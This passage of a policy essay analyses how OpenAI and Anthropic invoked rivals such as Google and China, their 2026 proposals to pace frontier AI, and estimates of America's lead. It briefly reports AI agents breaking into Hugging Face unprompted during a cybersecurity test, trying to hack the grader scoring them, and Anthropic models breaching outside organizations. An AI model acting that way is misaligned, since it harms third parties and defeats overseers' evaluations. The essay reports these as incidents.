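This limits what a lead over China could achieve. Suppose that America is 18 months ahead of China, that Anthropic is two months ahead of OpenAI, and that making a new model safe would take six months. America could delay for six months and still be a year ahead of China. But even if Anthropic counted a two-month lead as significant, it could stop delaying after two months, with most of the safety work undone. Anthropic's own best case for 2028 is a situation like this, with several American labs sharing the frontier.

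Karnofsky denied that the companies were in a prisoner's dilemma, because some of them would exploit a rival's pause. But players in a prisoner's dilemma do exploit each other's restraint, and the usual remedy is a rule that binds all of them. Karnofsky agreed that "we can't leave this up to the companies". Williams and Freund thought Anthropic's own logic meant it should be pushing harder for regulation. Max Tegmark told Axios that the race was the companies' own fault, because they had stalled regulation for years when they could have pushed to turn their voluntary commitments into law.

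Anthropic did ask for regulation elsewhere. It had endorsed California's SB 53, and in another 2026 essay Amodei complained that policymakers were at least a year behind the technology. In 2023 he had told the Senate that a lead would give America "breathing room" to impose strict standards on its own companies. The 2028 paper also says democracies would have "breathing room" to set the rules for AI, but none of its three requests to Washington would require an American lab to slow down.

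## September to December 2026: slowing down while keeping a lead over China

In May 2026 Anthropic told Washington that its main task was to avoid squandering its lead over China. On 12 September Amodei wrote that companies "must slow the pace at which we improve the capabilities of AI models". He was still worried about China, but over the summer the best-known AI accidents had happened at OpenAI and Anthropic, which had spent years warning about careless developers.

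### Accidents at the companies that gave the warnings

In July, OpenAI agents, AI systems that carry out long tasks on their own, broke into Hugging Face, a website where developers share models, during a cybersecurity test. Nobody had told them to attack the site. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, later found that about 700 of some 1,200 agents had taken part. Amodei called them a "fanatically devoted collective" and wrote that they sacrificed themselves for the group's success and tried to hack into the "grader" that scored their work.

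Anthropic's models had done similar things on a smaller scale. The company disclosed in July that its models had breached three outside organizations during badly configured tests. Amodei wrote that every frontier company should act as if the Hugging Face break-in had happened to it.

The break-in hurt nobody and did little economic damage. Amodei worried that a more capable swarm that behaved no better could cause a catastrophe. Within 6 to 12 months, he feared, such a swarm might take over "the entire internet" by hijacking computers and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. He gave no calculation, so this is best read as an informed fear.

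The incidents also weaken the companies' reason for existing. Under the inequality for joining a race, a newcomer helps only if it would handle AGI better than its rival. If OpenAI and Anthropic can't reliably control their own agents, their advantage over a supposedly careless lab is smaller than their founders thought.

Amodei's other reason to slow down was recursive self-improvement, which he thought had made progress drastically faster since about the summer. METR later found some support for this at Anthropic, where it reviewed internal data and interviewed staff from August to October. According to the software blog Tech Trenches, METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as before (range 1.3 to 3 times), and attributed around 80% of the speed-up to Anthropic's use of its own AI. METR thought most of the gain came from AI helping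 researchers rather than working alone. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

Some of the harshest criticism came from inside the two companies. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote that no lab had solved alignment and monitoring well enough "to continue responsibly scaling at maximum speed for much longer", as Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* reported. Jacob Coxon, a researcher leaving Anthropic, said both companies were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives". Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, supported him and believed that the company meant well but still had no plan for aligning a superintelligence.

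At the end of July, more than 1,100 AI workers signed a letter called "Pacing the Frontier", and both companies endorsed it, according to press reports collected by The AI Daily Brief. The signatories asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development", as quoted in AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*. They did not ask for a slowdown itself, so the companies could endorse the letter without changing their plans.

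The Hugging Face break-in had more effect on the public. In ChinaTalk's podcast discussion *ModelTalk*, the writer Jasmine Sun said that many Americans were already angry about data centers and distrusted AI companies. The break-in gave them a reason to listen to safety researchers, whom much of the left had dismissed as part of the same industry.

### Amodei's three steps

Amodei used "pacing" to mean giving companies enough time to make their models safe and outsiders enough time to confirm it. He did not want to halt training. His plan had three steps, which companies and governments could take in any order.

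First, each frontier company would let a team of outside evaluators, such as METR, work inside it with access like an employee's. They would check whether the company kept its safety commitments, report incidents, and examine both its finished models and how it trained them. Anthropic committed to this on its own, and OpenAI soon followed. OpenAI's 2018 Charter gave outsiders no say in whether a project was careful. Embedded evaluators could make that judgement, at least at companies that let them see enough.

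Second, companies in democratic countries would agree on common safety standards and on limits to "the rate of unchecked AI progress". Amodei warned that some of this would be legally difficult without government support, since competition law restricts agreements between rivals. Third, democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones "to the extent this is possible", while taking seriously how hard it would be to verify compliance.

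As in his 2024 entente, democracies would agree among themselves before dealing with China. They were mainly supposed to build faster and get ahead in 2024, but now they would also restrain one another.

Amodei still supported the other half of the entente, restricting China's access to computing power. *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* (Stan, 2026) reports that he wanted Washington to keep advanced chips and chipmaking machines from China, and to act against smuggling and China's remote use of foreign data centers. He also wrote that a Chinese lead in AI "would pose grave danger".

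So he feared both carelessness and China, and his fear of China limited what he would do about carelessness. He wanted companies to slow down "without sacrificing commercial advantage or the United States' lead in AI". He also thought even an extra year or two before models reached critical levels could greatly reduce the risk, if researchers used the time well.

Altman agreed that companies needed to pace frontier AI development. A few days later he added that "no amount of American competitive pressure should justify recklessness", according to Free Press Journal's *'We Are Unapologetically On Team Humanity'*. In May 2025 he had told the Senate that requiring government approval before a release would be "disastrous", partly because America's lead was so short. Now he welcomed a federal framework and said companies should start without waiting for a law or an exemption from competition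 rules. He said OpenAI already wrote an explicit safety case before large reinforcement learning runs it expected to make a model much more capable.

Altman warned that humanity might lose control of AI and that "one person or company" might use it to impose a worldview on everyone else. He didn't want a single country or lab to gain outsized power. This position is much closer to what OpenAI's founders told one another in 2017 than to his 2024 article, where he presented democratic and authoritarian AI as the only options.

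### Washington and Beijing respond

The Trump administration was not interested in slowing down. "We can't pause. You can't, because the Chinese won't pause," Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said a few days before Amodei's essay came out, according to Axios. If China pulled ahead, he added, nothing else would matter. According to Alberto in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, Trump answered the essay by saying that "whoever wins AI wins". Leavy (2026) raises the same objection in the title *Anthropic’s AI slowdown plan is a gift to China*.

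OpenAI and Anthropic could not easily object, because both had made this argument. In February 2025 Amodei had called it "absolutely correct" that slowing down would let China jump ahead if the two countries were level. He could reply that they weren't level, and that he had always wanted a lead so that America would have time to be careful. But an official who has come to believe that second place is a disaster has little reason to give up any of the lead.

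Trump did accept some oversight. On 29 September, he and the heads of six technology companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Amodei later said it advocated steps similar to embedded evaluators. The accord was voluntary and did not limit how fast anyone could develop AI.

Beijing responded mainly to the request for chip controls. China's commerce ministry called Amodei's essay "further proof that the US is pursuing technological hegemony in AI", Stan reports. Guo Jiakun, a foreign ministry spokesman, said that "fear-mongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would only hamper global governance of AI, according to Global Times' *GT Economic Investigates* (2026). Alberto attributes the phrase "Cold War playbook" to Xi Jinping, but this is uncertain because the official remarks that Stan and Global Times quote come from the ministries, and Global Times also publishes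 harsher commentary of its own.

Global Times quoted several researchers who criticised the plan. Xiang Ligang, who comments on technology policy, pointed out that Amodei was openly trying to widen the American lead while admitting that pacing would eventually need China's cooperation. A state newspaper was unlikely to quote Amodei's supporters, but Xiang had identified a real problem. A government deciding whether to join an agreement will consider what happens if it complies, and under Amodei's plan China would accept limits on its speed while still lacking the chips to catch up. It might accept anyway if it feared an accident enough.

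In September, around Xi's state visit to the United States, the two governments did reach a smaller agreement, to set up a hotline for reporting AI incidents and to keep talking about AI. Amodei applauded the hotline and the efforts to encourage cooperation. A hotline helps with accidents, which both countries have reason to fear, and doesn't require either country to slow down.

### The six-week delay

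On 30 November, eleven days after Anthropic's shares began trading, Amodei published the second part of his essay. Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Pretraining is the long first stage in which a model learns from a huge body of data. Amodei said that no particular incident had caused the delay and that Anthropic would extend it if safety progress was still unsatisfactory in January, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*.

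Anthropic used the time to move staff and improve security. Dozens of engineers had moved from capabilities work to safety, monitoring and related teams, and more than 100 other employees were following them, according to UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026). The company had also fixed more than 18,000 internal vulnerabilities and begun training sensitive models on isolated computers, which makes them harder to steal. Smaller research projects continued, and Amodei acknowledged that these would make up some of the lost time.

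He also set out five principles for a federal law. Companies would assess a model's risks before training it and before using it internally, as well as before selling it. Government agencies or licensed outsiders would test models and could block dangerous ones. Every frontier company would have embedded evaluators. The other two principles dealt with speed.

One proposal would slow recursive self-improvement by making a company wait about 60 to 90 days after training a significantly more powerful model before using it to help build later ones. A government agency could extend the wait, and there would be narrow exceptions for safety work. Amodei compared this to the control rods that slow the reaction in a nuclear reactor. Anthropic would start with a voluntary wait of 14 days.

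The other would slow the frontier more directly. A law could cap the compute companies spend on improving capabilities, or bar them from training or releasing models above certain capability levels until their safeguards caught up. Amodei preferred the second approach, with an agency setting the levels. It is better aimed at the danger but harder to enforce. On *ModelTalk*, the AI researcher Nathan Lambert argued that nobody can measure the frontier, whereas a government can at least count chips.

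This request went much further than Anthropic's March 2025 submission to the White House, which would have made tests compulsory only after evidence of critical national security risks. But Amodei rejected a pause because, he wrote, "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first", AI would bring great benefits, and it was possible to build it safely.

Only the first reason involves a rival. Discussing the essay in his newsletter, thezvi, Zvi Mowshowitz wanted Amodei to say whether he would support an indefinite pause if every relevant country joined it. If he would, China is the obstacle, and a verified treaty could remove it. Otherwise, Anthropic would want to keep building regardless of what China did, which is what Mowshowitz suspected. He also saw no explanation of why Amodei believed Anthropic could build superintelligence safely, or how it would find out in time if it couldn't.

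On China, Amodei asked for three bills on chips: MATCH, AI Overwatch and Chip Security. According to Mowshowitz, Amodei argued that America had other ways to hold China back and was far enough ahead to take reasonable precautions.

### OpenAI's limit on superintelligence

A few hours later, Altman and Brockman published their own proposal, OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, which named no country. They wrote that keeping people in control was both the reason to continue building AI and the reason to limit "how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people".

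They looked at AI from commercial, national and human points of view. Commercial competition, they wrote, gives people choice and "helps prevent a concentration of power". Brockman had hoped for something similar in 2016. From the national point of view, countries have a growing stake in developing the most capable systems. They justified the limits from the human point of view.

The limit would apply even to a system that did what its makers intended. According to NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026), OpenAI thought a perfectly aligned superintelligence could still end up beyond human control. This concern extends beyond careless labs, since even the most careful lab could build such a system. The limit could rise as safety methods and people's abilities improved.

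OpenAI suggested setting the levels using perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text, together with other tests. A perplexity of 10 means that the model is, on average, as unsure of the next piece of text as if it had ten equally likely options, so lower is better. OpenAI called perplexity the nearest thing it had to a model's IQ and promised to publish its own results over time. Pachocki acknowledged that labs calculate perplexity differently, which makes comparison hard, UA.News reported. To pass the first level, a company would mainly have to show that people could still monitor what its model was doing.

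OpenAI said it had paused training and evaluation of its most capable models in September at a "real competitive cost", and that it was making major safety decisions without knowing whether other labs followed similar standards. In the terms of the 2019 paper by Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, OpenAI didn't know how likely its rivals were to cooperate, so it couldn't tell whether its own restraint would benefit it, which is why it wanted shared standards. It also said it would rather never build superintelligence than give up human control, and that every frontier lab should be willing to promise the same.

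Amodei was more specific about enforcement than OpenAI. He wanted an agency that could block models, while OpenAI did not explain what government would do or what would happen to a company that broke the rules. Altman called his own proposal a "high-level idea" whose details would matter a lot.

### What a lead can pay for

Amodei defended six weeks as a "substantial" delay because American companies are rarely more than a few months apart and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. On those figures, six weeks would use up about an eighth to a quarter of the lead over China if China kept going at full speed.

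The race model of Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman gives a rough idea of how much more time America could spend on safety. In the model, a leader can maintain a safety level of *Δ*/*e*, its lead divided by the enmity between the rivals. If stopping an authoritarian state from winning is worth any risk, *e* is 1, and the leader can use exactly its lead for safety. If we treat months as a stand-in for capability, a country nine months ahead can spend nine months on precautions, which leaves it level with a rival that took none. With *e* at 0.5 it could spend eighteen months, because the rival would prefer the leader's safe victory to the gamble needed to overtake it.

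Amodei thought an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk, but the lead he described was 6 to 12 months. America can't slow down by two years and stay ahead unless its lead grows or China slows down too.

ChinaTalk argued that China probably would slow down, at least partly, because so much of its progress comes from following American work. It compared this to drafting in cycling, where the rider behind faces less wind and can keep up with less effort. Chinese labs can distil American models, copy methods that American labs have already proved, and buy the same training materials months later for much less. They may also steal secrets.

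ChinaTalk combined two sets of figures to estimate what this is worth. Epoch, a research organization, found that Chinese models have trailed the American frontier by about seven months on average. IFP, a think tank, estimated the lead from compute. The top American labs have about 16 times as much compute as Chinese labs, even counting what the Chinese labs rent abroad, and past trends suggest that this should put the American labs about 13 months ahead. IFP estimated that distillation lets China recover about 6.5 of those months, which leaves a gap close to the one Epoch observed.

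ChinaTalk therefore put China six to seven months behind, and 13 to 14 months behind if it couldn't follow American work. The distillation figure is the weakest part of this estimate because it relies on scarce evidence, such as DeepSeek's experiments with R1. If distillation were worth only three months, China would trail by about ten months without it. But Epoch counts from a model's public release, and American labs often use their best models internally for months before that. ChinaTalk estimated that this could add two months to the real lead.

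Suppose American labs wait six more months before releasing each new model but keep developing at the same speed. Chinese labs would have nothing new to learn from during the delay, which may set them back about as much as the extra time helps them catch up. The delay would give testers more time and might even widen the true gap, which includes unreleased models. But it isn't pacing, because the American labs' internal models would keep improving, and much of Amodei's fear was about what companies do with those.

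Limits on compute would slow the internal models too. ChinaTalk expected them to shrink the lead but probably not erase it, since each step in capability takes several times more compute than the last. If a sixteenfold advantage adds 13 months to a lead, and each doubling contributes equally, halving American compute would shorten a seven-month lead by a little over three months. But American labs would still have eight times as much compute as Chinese ones, and a Chinese lab that got close to the frontier would have less left to copy.

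The fight against distillation complicates this argument. Anthropic says early evidence suggests that its new defences have cut the data distillers collect by 90% to 99%. If those defences last, China should fall further behind, which would give America more room to slow down. But China would also depend less on American releases, so delaying them would slow it less. The defences may not last, however. ChinaTalk cites a campaign by Alibaba in September that involved 151 million exchanges, compared with about 16 million for all three companies Anthropic accused in February. The campaign targeted software engineering, where Chinese labs are closest to American ones and where a good model is most useful for building its successor.

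The estimate supports modest American rules without a Chinese agreement, but not a slowdown as long as some researchers think necessary. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, argued that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, far longer than any plausible American lead. He wanted to pause AI research and development as soon as possible, to gain time and to show China that America was serious, and then try very hard to negotiate a slowdown. He would resume only if China seemed determined to race regardless, and then as slowly as possible without losing.

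Lifland and Amodei both wanted to avoid a Chinese victory, but they disagreed about how long it takes to make superintelligence safe. If it takes one year, ChinaTalk's figures suggest that America may be able to do it alone. If it takes ten, a lead of 7 or even 14 months hardly matters, and America needs China's help.

### A pause that outsiders can't check

Critics complained that nobody outside Anthropic could verify its delay. Tech Trenches pointed out that outsiders never saw the original November date and won't see the day pretraining starts. The 14-day wait has a similar weakness, because Anthropic exempts safety work and decides what counts as safety work. Amodei himself wrote that "no one should trust self-regulation by large tech companies as a complete solution".

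The delay was probably real. Anthropic had disclosed it on 26 October in the filing for its stock market listing, where a false statement would carry legal risk. But the filing described it as a risk to investors, and five weeks later Amodei presented it as leadership on safety. Anthropic also released Claude Opus 5.5 ten days after the September essay and two more models on 9 November. Global Times also listed Anthropic's computing deals, including one worth $45 billion. These releases and deals don't contradict pacing as Amodei defined it, but they make the slowdown hard to see.

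Mythos is a better example of restraint. In October Amodei wrote that holding it back from February to June had probably lost Anthropic "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead". The delay was longer than six weeks and affected a product that Anthropic could have sold, though the estimate of the lost lead is again the company's own.

Embedded evaluators could answer much of the criticism. Karpf (2026), in *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, objected to Amodei's comparison with banking. Bank supervisors matter because the government can impose serious penalties, but METR can't fine Anthropic. He also noted that Amodei wasn't worried enough to delay Anthropic's listing, which raised $81 billion. Mowshowitz thought evaluators had not entirely received the employee-like access they were promised, because even well-meaning labs had intellectual property to hide.

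Amodei answered that only a law could make everyone comply. There was some doubt here too about what Anthropic wanted. In October *Politico* reported on a draft bill that the company had been promoting in Congress. According to Tech Trenches, the draft would have let only the Commerce Department ask a court to stop a model, and only if there was an imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage or more than 50 deaths or serious injuries. It would also have overridden some state safety rules. After criticism, an Anthropic policy lead promised to revise that part, and in November Amodei wrote that a federal law should be "a floor rather than a ceiling". He did not name a bill or a sponsor for the waiting period.

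## Why the rival changed, and whether the fear was justified

Three things could explain the move from Google to careless laboratories and then to China. OpenAI and Anthropic may have feared whichever rival was actually close to them. They may have named the rival their audience already feared, when that audience was recruits and donors and later when it was Congress. Or they may have chosen the rival that best supported what they wanted at the time. None of these explanations requires anyone to have lied. Amodei said in February 2025 that he had long wanted America to stay ahead and was only now talking about it, so a person can sincerely hold a belief and wait for the right audience before voicing it.

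The explanations lead to different predictions.

| Explanation | The named rival should change when | In private, the companies should | They should accept costs to oppose the rival |
|---|---|---|---|
| Closeness | Another developer catches up | Name the same rival as in public | Yes |
| Audience | They need to persuade somebody new | Name different rivals to different listeners | Only where the audience will notice |
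| Interests | They want something new | Treat the rival as useful | Only if somebody else pays |

We can't tell from timing alone why the rival changed, because in 2024 and early 2025 Chinese models were improving fast while both companies also wanted Washington's help with energy and chips. The earlier years are better evidence, and so are the occasions when a company gave something up.

### Who was really close

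In 2015 Google had far more money and computing power than any new laboratory could hope for, so OpenAI's founders had an obvious reason to fear it. After GPT-3 and ChatGPT, OpenAI was in front. A company in the lead worries about whoever is following, and OpenAI had many developers behind it, any of which might be careless. According to AI Futures Project's *Why America Wins*, companies constantly pick up one another's methods by reading published papers, talking to rival models and hiring rival researchers, which keeps the big companies in the United States and China within about a year of each other.

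Closeness in capability also helps to explain why China became the rival. In July 2023 Stuart Russell told the Senate that Chinese laboratories mostly made inferior copies of American systems. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (Abiri, 2025) reports that the performance gap between American and Chinese systems then fell from nine to two percent in thirteen months. Altman and Amodei began to write about authoritarian AI at roughly that time, though both did so before DeepSeek's models made the narrowing gap widely known.

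But other American companies were even closer. In November 2026 Amodei estimated that they were at most a few months apart and that China was 6 to 12 months behind. So closeness doesn't explain why Altman's 2024 article was about China rather than Google or Anthropic.

A defender could reply that China deserves more fear, even as a more distant rival, because its victory would be so much worse. That is reasonable, but China was no more democratic in 2018, when OpenAI's Charter did not mention it.

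The private evidence is mixed too. Musk's 2017 email about China shows that the worry existed before anyone was writing for Congress. But if *The New Yorker*'s account is right, OpenAI's leaders were discussing China as a possible customer that year. When Amodei explained to his staff in 2025 why Anthropic needed Gulf money, he was thinking mostly about American competitors.

### What Washington already believed

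Washington worried about Chinese AI well before OpenAI or Anthropic made it a main argument. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* traces the fear to 2017, when China's government published its plan to lead the world in AI by 2030. In 2018 Mark Zuckerberg told the Senate that restricting American work on facial recognition would let Chinese competitors get ahead. In 2021 a national commission chaired by Google's former chief executive, Eric Schmidt, warned that America was not prepared for China's progress. The Biden administration imposed broad controls on chip exports to China in October 2022, a month before ChatGPT appeared.

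The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control* describes the same shift, arguing that a general concern about the misuse of advanced AI became a concern about China in particular in 2021 and 2022. If that dating is right, OpenAI and Anthropic made the shift about two years after Washington.

The best evidence on what legislators believed comes from *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI* (Leach, 2026). Leach studied six hearings on AI that a Senate subcommittee held in 2023 and 2024, in which 21 people testified over about 15 hours. She sorted passages of the testimony into themes and found that industry witnesses and senators shared three beliefs: that AI would bring enormous benefits, that nobody could stop it, and that American companies were building AI that carried American values. She calls the last of these "AI nationalism".

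Two of the beliefs are close to the premises of the companies' own argument. At the first hearing, in May 2023, the Democratic senator Cory Booker said of AI that "there's no way to put this genie in the bottle". Chris Coons, another Democratic senator, said China wanted AI to "reinforce the core values of the Chinese Communist Party", and asked how America could promote AI that strengthened democracy. Altman testified at the hearing, and his article about democratic and authoritarian AI, fourteen months later, drew much the same contrast as Coons.

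Leach thinks senators took up AI nationalism after industry witnesses had laid it out, but her examples don't show that order. Coons spoke at the first hearing. The Nvidia executive she quotes on preserving the American lead appeared at the third, and the start-up founder who warned against copying Chinese regulation appeared at the fifth. The industry witnesses she quotes on this theme from the first hearing talked about innovation and small companies. She gives representative examples but no counts, so we can't tell from the study how many senators agreed with Coons.

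Some of Washington's beliefs may still have come indirectly from the companies' own circle. Transformer reports that the people who prepared the 2022 chip controls included Jason Matheny, who had once studied existential risk at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, where the race model of Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman originated. Two research organisations that influenced the administration, RAND and the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, had received money from Open Philanthropy, a foundation that had also given OpenAI $30 million and has close links with Anthropic. Open Philanthropy, since renamed, is Transformer's main funder, so the site had no obvious reason to exaggerate the foundation's influence.

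All this makes the audience explanation plausible, but it doesn't fit 2023 well. Some senators were ready to hear about China that spring, and if the companies had only been saying what Congress wanted to hear, China would have been their main subject. Instead, Altman asked Congress for regulation, proposed an international inspectorate and invited Chinese researchers to help with safety. Amodei warned the Senate about "adversaries" but put testing first. The companies didn't make full use of this audience until at least a year later.

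### What the companies wanted

OpenAI's requests changed more than its audience did. In 2023 it proposed inspections and limits, which any developer's carelessness could justify. In its March 2025 submission it asked for legal protection, copyright freedom and help with energy. A fear of accidents doesn't justify these requests, but a race against China can support them all. Transformer counts more than 30 mentions of China in the submission, with at least one in every policy proposal. It also quotes Samm Sacks, a researcher at the think tank New America, on an "open secret" of Washington politics: "attach the word China to anything and you can get it done."

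Brockman has used the same argument in elections. In August 2025 he and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz launched Leading the Future, a political fund that raised over $100 million. It opposes policies that "enable China to gain global AI superiority".

AI Now Institute's *AI Arms Race 2.0* calls the arms-race story "a critical asset for US AI firms" because it wins them support from the US government and potentially other governments. Common Dreams' *The 'AI Race' Against China Is a Dangerous, Dishonest Narrative* goes much further, calling the Chinese threat "nothing more than a performative manipulation" by technology executives and officials who need to justify an unpopular industry. It cites a Gallup poll in which 71% of Americans opposed data centers in their area.

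That version is too strong. It can't easily explain why Anthropic banned Chinese-owned customers when, by the company's own estimate, the ban cost hundreds of millions of dollars. Transformer, which is critical of the race story, acknowledges that some of the story's supporters are "true believers with legitimate concerns".

People have also used the same rivalry to argue for opposite policies. Jensen Huang, who wants to sell Nvidia's chips in China, has said that China is "just nanoseconds behind". David Sacks, until recently the White House's chief adviser on AI, said that "every month counts" while pushing to loosen restrictions on Nvidia's foreign sales, according to the non-profit 80,000 Hours. Anthropic uses the rivalry to argue that America should sell China no advanced chips. Each company's interests may explain what it asks for when it invokes China, but they don't show that the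 fear is invented.

Interests don't explain 2026 very well either. OpenAI presumably still wanted cheap power and light regulation, and the Trump administration still wanted to hear about beating China. Yet both companies asked for a slower pace, and OpenAI's November proposal named no country. The main change was that their own agents had broken into other organizations' computers. Public alarm had also grown, so the audience explanation is still partly right if the audience is the public. But OpenAI's September pause and Anthropic's four-month delay of Mythos were expensive by the companies' own account, and the companies took both steps because of what powerful models might do, whoever built them.

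OpenAI's interests best explain its position in 2024 and 2025, since the rival it named changed along with its requests and there is little sign that it gave up much to oppose China. Real fear is a better explanation for Anthropic, because Amodei had wanted to protect the American lead in chips since at least 2023 and the company gave up revenue over China. A new administration that disliked regulation would then explain why he became so much louder in January 2025. The judgement about Anthropic is less secure, because most of the private evidence on the company comes from a single leaked memo.

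### Whether China is racing to AGI

The fear of China could be sincere and still mistaken. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue that the case for racing depends on somebody else racing or being likely to, so America has no urgent need to race if China isn't planning to build AGI quickly. They don't think a race to AGI is under way, despite what politicians say. They add that a race needs a defined end, which is why nobody speaks of a GDP race. Heavy Chinese spending on AI therefore doesn't by itself show that China is racing to AGI.

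Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh made the best-known case against the race story in *The Most Dangerous Fiction* (2025). In a passage quoted in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, he concludes that the idea of China racing to superintelligence and lasting dominance is "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors". He is less sceptical that such dominance is possible. According to an extract in *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025), he accepts that AI may at some point let the leader hold and extend its advantage indefinitely.

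In April 2026 he and co-authors Yi-Ling Lu, Coleman Snell and Shakeel Hashim followed this with *When the chips are down*, which traces how technology companies have used the story to promote export controls, military contracts and lighter regulation. The Transformer article, based on that paper, compares the story with what the Chinese government has published and done.

China's main national plan for AI, the AI+ Initiative, aims to put AI to use across industry, with economic growth and an ageing population as the most pressing concerns. It doesn't mention AGI or superintelligence. In the five-year plan released in March 2026, China does say it will "explore development paths for general artificial intelligence", but doesn't commit to any. The country's top planning body has compared AI to the steam engine and electricity. The government has made no concerted move to pool the country's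 computing power, which, according to the article, any serious state project to build AGI would require.

The last point is the strongest, because a government can leave an ambition out of a public plan much more easily than it can hide a huge building programme. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* notes that neither country has imposed the secrecy and technology controls of the nuclear arms race. It adds that America's repeated loosening of its chip controls suggests that Washington hasn't consistently acted as if it were in a race either.

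The Chinese government also told its AI companies to hold off buying Nvidia's H200, one of the company's best chips, in order to protect China's own chipmakers, according to 80,000 Hours. The United States had approved sales of the chip in January 2026. A government that believed the next two years would decide the century would be unlikely to turn it down. The decision fits better with expecting a long competition and wanting to stop depending on American suppliers.

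Asia Society's *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race* argues that China is increasingly competing over innovation and platforms, while America invests in an arms race. It notes that China accounts for 54% of the world's industrial robot installations and adds more electricity capacity each year than all other countries combined.

On the other side of the argument, the heads of DeepSeek, Zhipu and Alibaba have all spoken of pursuing AGI. Alibaba's chief executive has called it the company's primary objective, according to a Bloomberg headline cited by Amadori and colleagues. Dodge and Hochberg (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would be a Disastrous Mistake*, argue that the United States and China are both investing exponentially more in AI because it can greatly amplify a state's power.

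American companies are spending far more than Chinese ones. Kyle Chan, a China specialist at Brookings, told a House committee in April 2026 that Alibaba planned to invest more than $53 billion in AI over three years. That is about $18 billion a year, less than a quarter of what Microsoft spent in 2025. Four American companies planned to spend $650 billion in 2026.

China's low spending would show a lack of interest only if its laboratories could use more money effectively, and they say they can't. IT Brief New Zealand reports that a speaker at a debate quoted DeepSeek's chief executive as saying "Money has never been the problem for us" and that the problem was the ban on advanced chips. David Feith, writing for the Hudson Institute, reports that leaders at Alibaba and Tencent have described the same limit. Chinese companies have also worked hard to get around it. According to 80,000 Hours,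 they bought more than a million Nvidia graphics cards in 2026 to run AI, though such cards are normally used for games and design. In 2025 four engineers flew from Beijing to Malaysia with suitcases full of hard drives to train a model on servers they had rented there.

People who work that hard for computing power are trying to keep up at the frontier. So the labs and the government seem to want different things. Several Chinese companies want to build AGI, while the government has so far shown more interest in factories and in independence from American chips. Chinese researchers also disagree about how to build AGI. Transformer reports that Andrew Yao, China's only winner of the Turing Award, computing's highest prize, believes that true AGI must be able to interact with the physical world. If he is right, making language models ever larger will not be enough to reach AGI.

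The companies can reasonably answer that China needn't be racing now to take a lead that others leave open. Aschenbrenner wrote in 2024 about what would happen "if and when" the Communist Party mobilized for AGI, so even he didn't claim that it already had. Chinese models are about half a year behind, so Chinese laboratories would only have to carry on while the Americans stood still. And a government that had shown no interest in building AGI could still take control of one that a private company had built.

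This is a strong argument against a long halt by America alone, but a much weaker one against a delay of a few months, because China would need chips to mobilize late. Feith cites estimates that Huawei would produce only 1% to 2% as much advanced AI computing power as the United States in 2026. If the Chinese government changed its mind, it would need time to make more chips or buy them abroad, and Americans would probably notice.

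Treating a possible racer as an actual one could also push it to race. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum accept that racing might be right against an opponent who was certain to race, but *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* warns that China may feel compelled to race if the story of a race takes hold. A small piece of evidence for this comes from July 2025, when the White House published its AI Action Plan, which opens by saying that America is racing for "global dominance". Samm Sacks was at a conference in Shanghai where a Chinese participant said the line made things very hard for people in China who were arguing for safety guardrails.

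### How large a lead would be enough

Amodei's plan for pacing allows American companies to slow down by up to the size of their lead. Zilan Qian, who studies Chinese AI policy at the research organisation GovAI, heard the same idea from several people on a visit to Washington. They told her that stricter export controls and action against distillation would put America further ahead, and so make it more comfortable with slowing down. She asked, "How far ahead is far ahead?" Nobody had a clear answer, and in his September essay Amodei says only that the lead should be "as large as possible".

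Qian argues that the problem is mainly psychological. Tests have consistently put Chinese models months behind, yet people keep saying that China is catching up or about to win, because they judge how big a lead they need by how threatened they feel. When the benchmarks look reassuring, they point to another Chinese advantage. Qian lists six. Talent, electricity and data supposedly help China build better models, while commercial success, popular open-weight models and wide adoption supposedly let it gain more from the models it has.

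She thinks the first three matter little at the frontier. Of 100 leading researchers of Chinese origin who worked at American institutions in 2019, 87 still did in 2025. China generates about twice as much electricity as the United States, but industry uses nearly two-thirds of it, and extra power can't make up for missing chips. Laboratories in both countries train their models mostly on data from the same internet, where only about 1.1% of the content is in Chinese. Progress increasingly comes from the later stages of training, which need specialized material that Chinese laboratories still have to buy.

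America can slow down for safety only if its lead is longer than officials think it must keep. Suppose it is seven months ahead, and officials think it must always keep seven months in hand. That leaves no time for safety. New chip controls then double the lead to fourteen months. If officials now feel safe only with fourteen, America still has no time for safety, and the controls have made China more hostile with no gain in safety.

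Qian is assessing a fairly short slowdown, though. Electricity and talent could matter a lot over ten years, so her reassurance doesn't apply to the long pause that some safety researchers want.

Anthropic could answer that nobody knows how long it will take to make these systems safe, so America should keep as large a lead as possible. It has also given up some of its own lead by holding back Mythos and delaying its next model by at least six weeks, which counts against the claim that no lead is ever enough. But Anthropic hasn't said how many months ahead America needs to be, so nobody can tell when the lead is large enough. Qian's criticism applies even better to the Treasury Secretary, who told the companies they couldn't pause because China wouldn't, although America was ahead.

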